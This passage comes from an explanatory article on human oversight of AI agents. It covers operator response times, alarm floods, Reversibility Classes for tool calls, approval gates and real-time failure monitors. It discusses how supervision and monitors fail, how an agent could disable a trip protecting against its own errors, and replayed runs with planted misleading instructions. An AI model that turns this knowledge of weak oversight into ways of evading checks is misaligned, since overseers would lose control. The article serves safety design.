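σ = ln(60 ÷ 10) ÷ 1.645 = 1.09

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve to its 95th percentile. Thirty minutes is ln(30 ÷ 10) ÷ 1.09, or about 1.01 standard deviations, above the median. About 16% of a bell curve lies beyond that point, so the dispatcher will be late for roughly one error in six.

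The mean of this distribution is 18 minutes, which also looks comfortable. The dispatcher would need 40 minutes to be late no more than one time in ten, and just over two hours to be late no more than one time in a hundred.

These figures cover only the hours when she is at work. Suppose the shop starts delivering around the clock while she keeps a 40-hour week. If errors are equally likely at any hour, 76% of them will occur while she is away, and nearly all of those will wait too long. So will 16% of the errors that occur during her working hours, which brings the total to about 80% of all errors. A notification sent at 5:05 on a Friday afternoon may wait almost 64 hours.

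Unread notifications cause a less visible error in the estimate. If the dispatcher never opens one notification in 20, then even during working hours she misses the deadline for about 20% of errors instead of 16%. But a log that records only completed responses will still show 16%, so an organisation should count every unanswered notification as late.

### What process engineers require of an operator

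Process engineers decide whether an operator's response counts as protection in a layer-of-protection analysis. They estimate how often a hazard would arise and multiply that by the probabilities that each independent protection fails. If a vessel would burst once in ten years without protection, and the operator fails to prevent it one time in ten, the estimate is about one burst in a hundred years. If the operator never has enough time, the probability of failure is 1 and the estimate returns to one burst in ten years.

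The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, limits how reliable engineers should claim a human operator is. HSE puts the probability that an operator's action fails at 1 in 10 typically, and 1 in 100 at best. These figures must cover wrong actions as well as late ones. The dispatcher is late 16% of the time, so she would fail more often than the typical operator even if she never made a mistake.

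Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions in the Chemical, Oil & Gas, and Specialist Industries*, the protection must consist of a sensor, an alarm, the operator's response and the equipment through which the operator acts. If a company claims that these together reduce the risk by more than a factor of ten, the whole arrangement must meet IEC 61511, the standard for automatic safety systems. For a smaller claim, less demanding guidance applies, but the alarm still needs more documentation, training and testing than an ordinary one.

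Every alarm also needs a defined response and a setting that leaves operators enough time to carry it out, according to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* A British study that Foord cites found written responses for every alarm at a nuclear power station, but very rarely at other sites. Relying on alarms without considering the response time is becoming more common, according to *Determining the Effectiveness of the Human Safeguard*.

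The alarm must be independent of the failure it warns about. At the Buncefield oil depot in England, the failure of a level sensor also prevented the alarm that should have warned operators that a tank was too full, and fuel overflowed and exploded. An AI agent's reports on its own work lack this independence, because whatever causes an error may also stop the agent from reporting it.

### The figure of 20 to 30 minutes

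The two main guides to alarm design are EEMUA 191, from an equipment users' association, and the American standard ISA-18.2. In rationalisation, the design review described in both guides, engineers and operators justify each proposed alarm and record its cause, its consequence, the operator's action and the response time.

Engineers often cite EEMUA 191 for a minimum operator response time of 20 to 30 minutes. In 2016, Akintoye and Harrow used this figure to reject their three alarms, but they took it from the 2007 edition, which the 2013 edition had superseded. Foord reports that the 2013 edition sets no minimum because the time an operator needs depends on many things, and that the nuclear industry uses 30 minutes while other companies choose their own figures. HSE's guidance, updated in December 2020, lists the third edition of EEMUA 191, and the Institution of Chemical Engineers' alarm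 guidance draws on the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2. Anyone relying on a minimum should check the edition now in force.

Akintoye and Harrow argue that operators need time to detect, understand, decide and act. This is a good reason to have a minimum, but it doesn't explain why it should be 20 minutes rather than 10 or 40. The figure is best treated as a rule of thumb for trained operators in a staffed control room. A person who supervises an AI agent alongside other work may need longer, as the dispatcher does.

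### Alarm floods

Estimates of R usually assume that alarms arrive one at a time. In an alarm flood, more arrive together than the operator can deal with. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) defines a flood as beginning when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ending when the rate drops to fewer than five in ten minutes. Foord gives EEMUA 191's limits for a manageable load as fewer than ten alarms in the ten minutes after a major upset and less than one every five minutes over the long term.

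A flood of alarms lengthens the response because the alarms queue. Suppose the dispatcher takes two minutes to read and understand each notification. If one arrives every five minutes, they take up 40% of her time. If one arrives every minute, she falls behind. After an hour she has dealt with 30 of the 60 that arrived, and a new notification will wait another hour if she takes them in order, which adds an hour to R even though she is working as fast as before.

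Foord reproduces a fictional account by two researchers, Bransby and Jenkins, based on events reported to them and behaviour they observed during one plant upset. After a valve closes, an operator named Reg faces more than 30 alarms a minute for 20 minutes. He keeps silencing them without looking at the alarm list because he is busy trying to keep the rest of the plant running. When he opens the list after half an hour, it is eight pages long, and he overlooks a high-level alarm in the middle of the fifth page. Gas escapes and ignites soon afterwards.

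Alarm priorities are supposed to show operators which alarms to answer first. EEMUA 191 recommends that about 5% of alarms have high priority. Foord mentions a gas platform in the Mediterranean where 3,000 of the 6,000 alarms had top priority, so the priorities did not help operators choose between them.

Floods of alarms tend to occur when a supervisor is most needed, because the fault that causes the harm also sets off the alarms. Many copies of an AI agent with the same faulty instruction can produce hundreds of notifications at once. The supervisor will then take far longer to respond than when the organisation measured response times on single notifications.

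### Why response times need rechecking

A response time that was correct when a plant opened may be wrong ten years later. Valves begin to stick, and deposits slow down sensors. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, shows how to allow for this when designing an automatic trip. If the growth compounds, then

response time after n years = response time when new × e^(gn)

where g is the annual rate of growth. Dearden uses this formula to examine the rule of thumb that a trip should take less than half of the process safety time. At 7% a year, a response time doubles in ten years, so the rule allows for that much growth. For equipment in which deposits or corrosion are likely, Dearden suggests 7% as a starting assumption and tests after three, six and twelve months. For equipment that isn't expected to slow down, he suggests 0.5%.

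Dearden's calculation concerns machines, but an operator who closes a valve from the control room depends on the same kind of valve. If the valve takes four minutes to close when new and slows by 10% a year, it will take nearly 11 minutes after ten years. R is then seven minutes longer, even if the operator is no slower.

Software does not stick or corrode, but it may slow down as its workload grows. A correction that takes two minutes for 1,000 records may take 20 for 10,000. The supervisor's own steps also change when the dispatcher takes on another duty or someone new replaces her. In *Can Your Operators Respond Quickly Enough to Safety Alarms?*, engineers from the process industry observe that a disproportionate share of incidents involved operator actions that came too late or did not go as planned. They argue that a company must define and validate both the action and the response time.

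### How people supervise a coding agent

Much less is known about the response times of people who supervise AI agents. Some of the most detailed evidence on their behaviour comes from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), published by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Its researchers analysed millions of interactions from two sources. They could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Data from the public API, through which other organisations' software uses Claude, covered a wider range of uses, but the researchers could examine only separate tool calls. They drew a random sample of 998,481 of these calls.

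The researchers could not read the underlying data for privacy reasons, so Claude classified it, estimating, for example, how risky each tool call was, whether a person was involved and whether the action was reversible. When the researchers checked its classifications against internal data, Claude was nearly always correct when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. Human involvement is therefore probably less common than the study reports.

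Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if a question requires an answer, Claude will give one for every conversation, even when the conversation contains little evidence. The February study reduced this problem by letting Claude answer that something could not be inferred.

Anthropic measured the length of turns in Claude Code. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then declined somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday to more narrowly defined work.

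Half of the turns therefore end before a supervisor like the dispatcher would notice a notification. Only someone watching the screen could interrupt these turns. A 45-minute turn leaves more time to respond, but it also gives the supervisor more reason to do something else.

People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with about ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that new users check actions before they happen, while experienced users monitor the agent and step in when necessary.

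Other explanations are possible, and Anthropic mentions some of them. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so new users may not have changed the setting. The comparison also includes only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been unusual from the start.

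The study counts interruptions but does not show whether they came in time, which is the main gap for estimating R. It does not record when an error occurred, when the user noticed it or whether it had already done harm. It also cannot show how many errors users missed. If 100 of 1,000 turns contained a serious error, 90 interruptions could have caught 90 of those errors or none. Many interruptions had little to do with errors. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user had received enough help to continue alone. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections.

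In the API sample, Claude judged that 73% of tool calls had a person involved in some way and only 0.8% were irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. That 0.8% is still about 8,000 calls. The percentage depends heavily on the other calls in the sample. A programming agent that edits a file 200 times adds 200 tool calls, which makes rare and serious actions a smaller fraction. Claude also judged each call separately, so the figure leaves out harm that builds up over many reversible actions. Some calls came from tests rather than real work, and Anthropic could not always tell which.

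Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each instruction led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100. Instructions from users whom Claude rated as experts in the task led to about 12 actions each, compared with five for novices. The study does not update the figures for approvals and interruptions in Anthropic's February study.

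### Whether overseeing agents wears people down

Supervising may also make supervisors slower. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, in which operators get less practice as a machine does more, and so are less prepared when it fails.

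Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents. Overseers need to pay attention, know what the agent is doing and understand the task well enough to recognise a mistake. But an agent that does most of the work gives them fewer chances to practise and produces more than they can review, so their skills decline and they begin to approve actions without looking closely. In terms of R, inattention delays detection, a poor grasp of the agent's recent actions delays understanding, and a loss of skill makes decisions slower or worse.

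Of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite for this, the research most relevant to agents found that experienced developers who oversaw coding agents relied on shortcuts. For example, they treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They became distant from the code they had to review, which made even simple faults hard to find. Some developers have also described the work as stultifying. These findings show that oversight can be poor, but not that the same people were better at it before.

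Other evidence concerns loss of ability more directly, but it doesn't come from supervising agents. One early study found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays, which does not show how quickly a supervisor would notice an agent's error. Older research on automation supports the general idea that people lose ability when they rely on machines, but the machines it studied were not AI agents.

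Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while following a plan with many steps. This is a reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt, especially if supervisors get training, breaks and better tools.

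Anthropic's reading, that experienced users monitor actively, may be compatible with this argument, although the two appear to conflict. The rise in interruptions is evidence that users don't stop paying attention, at least in programming, where people can test results easily, but it is weak evidence that they still catch the errors that matter. Users can interrupt more often because an agent is slow or needs information, and still miss more of its serious mistakes. Neither source measures how many errors the same supervisors catch over time.

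An organisation can make that measurement itself by planting known errors in an agent's output and checking whether the supervisor notices them, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. Because the organisation knows when it planted each error, it can also measure D and R, provided that the errors can't do any damage and the supervisor doesn't know when to expect them. Suppose the dispatcher corrects 45 of 50 planted errors in time in January, but only 35 of 50 in June. Her failure rate has risen from 10% to 30%, so the shop can no longer rely on her as much, even if the median time for her completed responses is still ten minutes.

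## Deciding whether an action can be undone

A supervisor who responds too late to prevent harm may still be able to reverse it, provided that D + R is shorter than the undo window, U. To apply this part of the condition, the supervisor must know what it would take to reverse each action and until when that is possible. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly: a complete record of that state, the authority to write it back, and no outsider who has seen the change or acted on it. Time limits and the side effects of recovery matter too, so there are five questions to ask of each action:

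1. Does a complete record of the earlier state exist?
2. Can the responsible person write it back without anyone else's help?
3. Has an outsider seen the change or acted on it?
4. How long does the undo window last?
5. What would the recovery destroy?

Suppose an AI agent tidying the descriptions in a museum's catalogue misreads an instruction at 3 p.m. and overwrites 300 of them. The museum can restore all but 12 from a copy it made at 2 a.m. that day. A curator rewrote those 12 later that morning, so her versions are lost unless she kept her drafts.

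A system has to save the information needed to reverse an action before taking it, because the action may destroy that information. *CoAgent* (2026), which describes a system for agents that work on the same data, gives the example of a command that deletes a whole database. Each tool in that system saves this information before carrying out a command and comes with a script that can reverse the command. The system discards the saved information once the agent's session is final, after which the command can no longer be undone.

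The curator, who supervises the agent, cannot load the museum's copy herself. Only the IT department can, and it takes about four hours. The error can still be reversed, but R should include those four hours. Waghmare and Sufi are stricter and don't call an action restorable if its reversal depends on another person.

At six each evening, the museum publishes the day's changes on its website. Until then, no visitor can have read the wrong descriptions. Afterwards, an auction house may copy a false attribution into its sale catalogue, which the museum cannot correct by restoring its own database. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, notes that outside effects often cannot be literally undone because the agent does not own them. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey provide any way to roll back what an agent has done.

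For a full reversal, U is only three hours, because outsiders may see the errors from six o'clock, even though the museum keeps each nightly copy for 14 days. The IT department needs four hours to load a copy, so it would miss that deadline even if the curator noticed the error at once. Loading the copy would also erase whatever staff had entered in the rest of the catalogue since two in the morning. Her best first step may be to stop the evening's publication, if she can do that herself, so that the catalogue can be repaired without the six o'clock deadline.

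### The cost of going back

The cost of reversing an action can also rise with time. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) gives the example of an agent that shops online, where returning an item costs ten units and every other action costs one. To get from a placed order back to an item in the cart, the agent must cancel the order, search for the item and add it again, which costs three units. Once the shop has shipped the item, the agent has to return it instead of cancelling, and the cost rises to 10 + 1 + 1 = 12.

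These figures apply only if the item is still available. If it sells out before the agent can add it to the cart, the agent has to search again, perhaps many times. Canonaco and colleagues therefore calculate two budgets. The weak budget covers the least demanding recovery that might succeed, and the strong budget covers the most demanding course the recovery could take. For placing an order, the weak budget is 12 and the strong budget is unlimited. For adding an item to the cart, the strong budget is one, because the agent either removes the item or, if the attempt failed, searches again. Canonaco and colleagues suggest letting an agent take actions with a small strong budget on its own, and asking a person about actions without an acceptable strong budget. A small weak budget is not enough, because the recovery may stay within it only with luck.

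### Restoration and compensation

Compensation, unlike restoration, leaves a difference that somebody has agreed to accept, though the difference can be tiny. Waghmare and Sufi used an agent's tool to create a table in SQLite, a small database program, and then deleted the table. For an ordinary table, this restored the database's contents and structure exactly. For a table that numbers its rows automatically, SQLite had also created an internal table to keep count, and that empty table remained after the deletion. Few people would mind the leftover table, but it makes the deletion compensation rather than restoration.

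It can be hard to say whether a remedy makes up for an action. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) call a sent email compensable because the sender can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi call the deliberate delivery of content to outsiders irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. The right label depends on how the email does harm. If it gives the wrong time for a meeting, a correction that arrives before the meeting prevents the harm. If it reveals someone's salary, the reader will still know the salary after a correction. A supervisor who cannot predict which kind of email an agent will send should treat sending it as irreversible.

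### The five Reversibility Classes

In November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi of Two Much Labs in Singapore published a scheme that assigns each tool call to one of five Reversibility Classes.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing. | Reading rows from a database | Act. |
| R1, restorable | The responsible person can write back a recorded state that no outsider has seen changed. | Saving a new version of a program's files | Act, then notify. |
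| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited cost. | Creating a database table | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget. |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort. | Closing a browser tab | Ask each time. |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it. | Sending a document to an outsider | Never act without explicit permission. |

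A call with several effects gets the highest class among them, and a call that the program does not recognise gets R4. The class can also depend on the details of the call, since a tool that edits files may have an option that only previews the edit. An organisation may lower a class if it records a reason, for example that it saves a copy before every edit to a private file, but a saved copy cannot lower the class of a disclosure. The program must receive confirmation of the copy before the edit goes ahead, or the original class applies.

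The classes describe tool calls that work as requested, so they do not cover faults in the tool. They also leave out how serious the harm is, so the supervisor has to judge separately whether the interim harm is tolerable.

### How far to trust the labels

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. They placed 333 tools (62.1%) in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 (21.5%) in R4. By these labels, more than half of the 203 tools that change anything are irreversible (R4), and about 15% allow exact restoration (R1).

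MCP lets toolmakers mark a tool as read-only, as destructive or as acting on the outside world, but under its specification, users should not trust these marks unless they trust the source. Waghmare and Sufi translated the marks into their classes for the 481 tools they could compare. The translated marks differed from their own labels for 118 tools, almost a quarter, giving a higher class for 85 and a lower class for 33. Ten tools marked as read-only were in R4 under their classification. Some disagreement was unavoidable because no combination of marks means "compensable". In the other cases, the comparison cannot show which label is right.

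The registry's labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi wrote with the help of AI. Sufi checked 150 of the tools and left two undecided for lack of evidence. Of the other 148 ratings, only 75 matched the registry, while 67 were higher and six were lower. The ratings matched for 58 of the 68 tools that the registry had placed at the ends of the scale (R0 and R4), but for only 17 of the 80 in the middle (R1, R2 and R3). Sufi agreed with the registry on only one of the 31 tools in R1, which is the only class in which the suggested rules let an agent change something without permission or an agreed budget.

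Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge the weakness of this review. Sufi, a co-author, approved an AI's suggestions in batches for 139 of the 148 ratings. The three-person comparison they had proposed did not take place, so no independent rater has assessed the tools. Their paper is also a preprint. Their program passed all 738 checks of its rules, but they derived the expected answers from the same rules, so the checks cannot show that the rules are right. An organisation can use the registry as a first guess, but should test an R1 label on its own system before relying on it.

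### When an undo erases later work

Waghmare and Sufi also ran experiments in which they carried out an undo and compared the result with the original. In one, a tool edited a text file, and in some cases a second person edited it afterward. They then tried three ways to undo the tool's edit: restoring the whole saved file, restoring it only if nobody had changed the file since, and using a merge. The merge compared the saved file, the tool's version and the current version to remove only the tool's changes.

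| Later edit | Put back the saved file | Put it back only if unchanged | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The original returns. | The original returns. | The original returns. |
| In another paragraph | The later work is lost. | The undo stops and the later work survives. | The tool's edit goes and the later work survives. |
| On the same line | The later work is lost. | The undo stops and the later work survives. | The undo stops and the later work survives. |

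Each result was the same for all four test files. When Waghmare and Sufi restored the saved file, it matched the original exactly. Comparing the two would have suggested that the undo was perfect, even though it had erased a colleague's work. The same thing happened in SQLite when somebody added a row to a table that the tool had created. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state but also deleted the new row.

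In Git, a program that records successive versions of files, the undo could remove the wrong change. A common way to undo a saved version is to step back one version from the latest. If a colleague had saved a version after the agent did, this removed the colleague's version from the current history and left the agent's in place, though the colleague's file remained on the disk. In another test, the undo lost Git's record of a merge in progress, although the registry classifies saving a version as R1.

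A more selective undo avoided some of this damage. After a tool changed a row in SQLite, Waghmare and Sufi restored the old values only if the row still contained what the tool had written. This preserved later changes to other rows. If somebody had since changed the same row, the undo did nothing, and a person would have had to decide which value to keep.

Testing an undo requires checking that the mistaken change is gone and that later legitimate work is still there. A change to a shared file may be reversible only until a colleague next edits the same line, which could be in a minute or in a month. The experiments tested changes made one after another, so they do not show what happens if someone is typing during the undo.

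Recovery also depends on the software the agent is using. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them. Text in a plain text box came back in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a rich-text editor came back in none of them. Closing a tab therefore doesn't always belong to the same class.

### Counting tools and counting uses

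The registry's figure of 21.5% can be consistent with Anthropic's estimate that only 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible, because the registry counts kinds of tool, while Anthropic counted uses. Suppose an agent has five tools, four for reading and editing private drafts and one for publishing them. Publishing makes up 20% of its tools, but if the agent publishes twice in 250 calls, publishing makes up only 0.8% of its calls.

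The two figures also come from different sets of tools, judged by different methods. Waghmare and Sufi labelled each tool by the broadest effect it could have, whereas Anthropic had its model Claude judge individual calls. A tool that can run any database command may therefore count as R4 in the registry even if an agent only uses it to read data.

Zhai and colleagues confuse the two kinds of count. They define an agent's reversibility ratio as the share of its tools that either change nothing or have an exact inverse. From this they infer that a series of n actions will contain, on average, at least

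(1 − reversibility ratio) × n

actions that cannot be reversed without a cost. For the agent with five tools, the ratio is 0.8, so the formula predicts at least 50 such actions in 250, when there were two. The inference would hold if the agent used all its tools equally often, but agents tend to read and edit far more than they publish.

An agent that has gone wrong may use any of its tools, so anyone deciding which permissions to withhold needs the count of tools. The count of uses is needed for planning how many approvals a person must answer.

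### How often the agent would ask

Waghmare and Sufi estimated the number of approvals from 2,158 recorded runs of the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet on two sets of test tasks. In 1,209 runs the agent faced only harmless tasks, and in the other 949 the testers had planted instructions to mislead it. The program checked each recorded call and would have asked a person before any call in R2, R3 or R4. It also raised a call to R4 if it could send data out after the agent had read some, unless the destination was on an approved list.

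The program would have made 1,904 approval requests across the 1,209 harmless runs, or about 1.6 per run, and would have stopped the agent at more than one call in five. The agent had originally succeeded in 770 of the harmless runs, but only 119 of those would have finished without a request. If a supervisor took two minutes over each request, answering them all would take about 63 hours. The requests are projections that nobody answered, so the replay cannot show whether people would have approved the right calls or what the agent would have done after a refusal.

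A much simpler rule, requiring approval before any call that writes something, would have produced 1,895 requests, so the five classes saved no approvals. They did better against attacks, though. In 29 runs where an attack had succeeded, Waghmare and Sufi could identify the action responsible. Their program would have asked about that action in all 29, compared with 18 under the simpler rule. All 11 additional cases depended on treating visits to web pages as a way for data to leak. When Waghmare and Sufi treated those visits as ordinary reading, their program's figure fell to 18.

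In this replay, Waghmare and Sufi simulated saving copies of private files in advance. This removed only one request from the harmless runs, because very few of the recorded actions met the conditions. Saving copies reduces approvals only if a copy can restore most of what the agent works on.

Refusing all irreversible actions would spare people from reviewing them, but it can also prevent useful work. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that looks for a way to undo each proposed change and blocks the change if it finds none or if the change's reversibility score is below 0.80. The tests covered six models on customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, and average task scores rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models did better on the airline tasks, but five did worse on the shop tasks, possibly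 because customers often legitimately want changes that are hard to reverse. The scores measure task success, not how much harm the program prevented.

### Always, maybe or never irreversible

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler scheme for a Microsoft research prototype whose agents browse the web and write code. Developers mark each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The user has to approve actions that are always irreversible, such as uploading a file, while the agent goes ahead with those that never are, such as scrolling. For actions that may be irreversible, such as clicking a button, a language model judges whether the particular action needs approval. The model's instructions cover irreversible changes, safety, privacy and effects on other people, and it must require approval when it is unsure.

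The middle group is necessary because the same type of action can have very different effects, such as when one click opens a menu and another buys a car. A model can consider the button's label and the preceding steps, but the screen may not show whether a backup exists or how long a shop accepts cancellations. Waghmare and Sufi's program uses fixed rules instead of a model, so people can check why it classified a call as it did, but somebody has to write a suitable rule in advance.

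Mozannar and colleagues do not report how often the model judges correctly. None of the 24 risky scenarios they staged succeeded against the prototype's normal configuration. But the prototype also asked users to approve new plans and kept the agents away from private files, so the result is weak evidence that the model judges accurately.

Of 12 people observed using the prototype, six thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, while several wanted to approve payments. Canonaco and colleagues' calculation supports treating the two actions differently, since it puts the cost of reversing an addition to the cart at only one unit.

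### Learning what is reversible

All of these schemes depend on people to write labels, rules or instructions. Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error, had earlier tried to have machines estimate reversibility themselves. Eysenbach and colleagues (2017) trained a machine to return to its starting state as well as to do its task. They treated a low estimated chance of returning as a warning that the machine was about to enter a state it could not leave. The machine needed practice at returning and some measure of whether it had succeeded, but it did not need a map of its environment.

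Krakovna and colleagues (revised 2019) measured how much an action reduced an agent's ability to reach other states, compared with a baseline such as doing nothing. This measure, called relative reachability, requires knowing or estimating which states lead to which. Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) instead estimated reversibility from the order of events. If an agent always sees whole vases before broken ones, breaking a vase is probably irreversible. This method doesn't require knowing in advance which states lead to which, but the agent needs enough experience to learn which changes never reverse. Both methods suit a simulation or a laboratory better than a company's bank account, because an agent should not have to make irreversible payments to learn that they can't be undone.

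### A series of reversible steps

Planning theory supports the idea that a series of reversible steps is itself reversible in a closed model, where nothing changes except through the listed actions. *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011) cites a lemma by Koehler and Hoffmann that if every action has an inverse, it is always possible to return to an earlier state.

Labels for separate actions do not guarantee this. Suppose a charity keeps its list of members on a server and a second copy on a laptop. Deleting either copy is reversible because the other remains, but an agent that deletes both destroys the list. The lemma still holds, but the second deletion should have been judged from the state after the first, where it has no inverse.

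Kang and colleagues score a series of steps by its lowest-scoring step, so a single irreversible step reduces the whole series to zero. This rule can still miss the charity's problem, because each deletion may score well on its own. Their program rebuilds its record of the current state at every turn, so it has a chance to reassess the second deletion after the first. Steps can also combine to disclose a secret. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has good reason to read a log, summarise it and notify colleagues, but passes on a secret from the log.

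Time can also make a series of actions irreversible. Suppose an agent makes one change a minute to a theatre's bookings, and the theatre can reverse each change for 30 minutes. A supervisor who first checks after an hour can reverse only the later half. If those changes depend on the earlier ones, reversing them alone may leave the bookings more muddled than before. If a reversal takes ten minutes, the supervisor must check at least every 20 minutes to reverse the whole series, even though no single change seemed urgent.

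## Matching the kind of supervision to the action

Once a supervisor has estimated H and U for an action, they can choose how to supervise it, which partly determines D and R. Someone who reads an agent's log every morning may learn of an error almost 24 hours after it happened, whereas with an alarm they might learn of it within a minute. The supervisor should test each kind of supervision using the delays it would produce, starting with the kind that interrupts the agent least.

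| Condition | Supervision | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| With periodic reviews, D + R is shorter than U and the interim harm is tolerable. | Review afterwards | Reads the records at set times and reverses errors. |
| With live monitoring, R is comfortably shorter than H minus D. | Monitor and interrupt | Answers alarms and stops the agent. |
| A device can measure how close the harm is, and the process has a safe state. | Automatic trip | Sets the limit beforehand and decides when to restart. |
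| A person can judge the action before it happens, and waiting does no harm. | Approval gate | Permits or refuses the action. |
| None of these conditions holds. | Prohibition | Withholds the permission or the tool. |

The supervisor reads down the table and stops at the first condition that holds.

Suppose a joinery workshop uses an AI agent to correct shelf locations in the stock list, set the temperature of the kiln that dries timber, and start a saw that cuts planks to length. A foreman supervises the agent during the day.

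| | Correct a shelf location | Heat the kiln | Cut a plank |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 10 minutes, when someone searches the wrong shelf | 6 hours, when the timber starts to crack | 5 seconds |
| U | 30 days, while the workshop keeps the old list | 6 hours | 5 seconds |
| D + R with a daily review | 24 hours + 1 hour | 24 hours + 1 hour | 24 hours + 1 hour |
| D + R with an alarm | Not needed | 30 minutes + 3 hours | 1 minute + 2 minutes |
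| Supervision | Review afterwards | Monitor and interrupt | Approval gate |

A wrong shelf location wastes a few minutes of someone's time, and the foreman can correct it weeks later, so a daily review is enough. A daily review would come far too late for the kiln, but an alarm gives the foreman five and a half hours to respond. He usually needs one hour. The table uses three hours because one response in a hundred takes that long, and "comfortably" should mean that even his slow responses arrive in time.

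An alarm cannot save a plank from being cut to the wrong length. An automatic trip would not help either, because the right length depends on what the customer wants, which the saw cannot measure. The foreman therefore approves each cutting list before the saw starts. He also prohibits the agent from ever switching off the kiln's safety devices.

### When the operator is too slow

At night the foreman is asleep and R rises to ten hours, so the kiln no longer meets the condition for monitoring. Like Akintoye and Harrow's three alarms, the kiln's alarm then does not count as a layer of protection, and an automatic function has to prevent the harm.

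In the workshop, the automatic function could be a switch that cuts off the heat at a set temperature. Suppose the agent would overheat the kiln on one night in a hundred. Without the switch, the workshop would lose three or four loads of timber a year, even with a loud alarm. With a switch that fails one time in a hundred, it would lose a load about once in 27 years.

The switch works because the kiln has a measurable limit and a safe state. The temperature shows how close the timber is to cracking, and timber in a cooling kiln just dries more slowly. Many tasks that people give to AI agents have no measurable limit. An agent that ranks applicants for an apprenticeship can treat them unfairly without any gauge showing it.

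A supervisor can sometimes limit the amount of work done between checks instead. If a wrongly cut plank costs $15 and the workshop can tolerate a loss of $300, a counter can stop the saw after 20 planks until somebody measures them. The counter doesn't measure the planks itself, so it also stops a saw that is working correctly.

A trip can also stop an agent in an unsafe state. Suppose an agent is replacing the door codes for 40 employees, and a trip stops it after it has cancelled all the old codes but before it has issued new ones. None of the employees can get in, even though the agent did nothing wrong. The designer of the trip should choose stopping points where the work is either complete or can be returned to its earlier state, and should test what happens if the agent is stopped between them. Slowing the agent down or removing one of its tools may also be safer than ending the whole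 task.

The trip has to work independently of the agent. If the agent can raise the kiln's temperature limit, an error in the agent may disable the protection against that error.

### Detecting failures as they happen

Where no gauge exists, a program could check the agent's behaviour instead. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* argues for automated monitors that follow an agent's actions, flag anomalies, and either halt the agent or alert a person. Its premise is that agents act directly on the world, so a failure can cause a loss before anyone has read the agent's output.

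Partnership on AI says that the need for detection depends on three factors:

- Stakes are how serious a failure could be. Access to medical or financial data raises them.
- Reversibility is how easily somebody can correct the failure.
- Affordances are what the agent's design enables it to do. An agent that chooses its own tools and remembers earlier sessions can fail in less obvious ways than one that follows a fixed procedure.

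No single monitor catches every kind of failure, so Partnership on AI recommends checks before an action, during it and across several steps.

Monitoring can shorten D, but if the monitor alerts a person, the rest of the response takes as long as before. If the monitor itself halts the agent, it is an automatic trip that relies on a judgement, which may be wrong, instead of a measured limit.

Even a small rate of false alarms can overwhelm a supervisor when errors are rare. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, of which ten are wrong. A monitor that catches nine of the ten errors and wrongly flags 1% of the correct actions produces about 109 alerts, only nine of which are genuine. Reviewing them at two minutes each takes the supervisor more than three and a half hours a day.

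Partnership on AI acknowledges that badly calibrated monitors can overwhelm people or miss critical failures, and that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent. It cites safety-critical industries as evidence that detection reduces harm. Their experience supports detecting failures early, but they can often measure a temperature or a pressure, while a monitor for agents may have to judge whether an action was sensible. Partnership on AI calls for more research on designing and evaluating such monitors.

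### How approval gates work and fail

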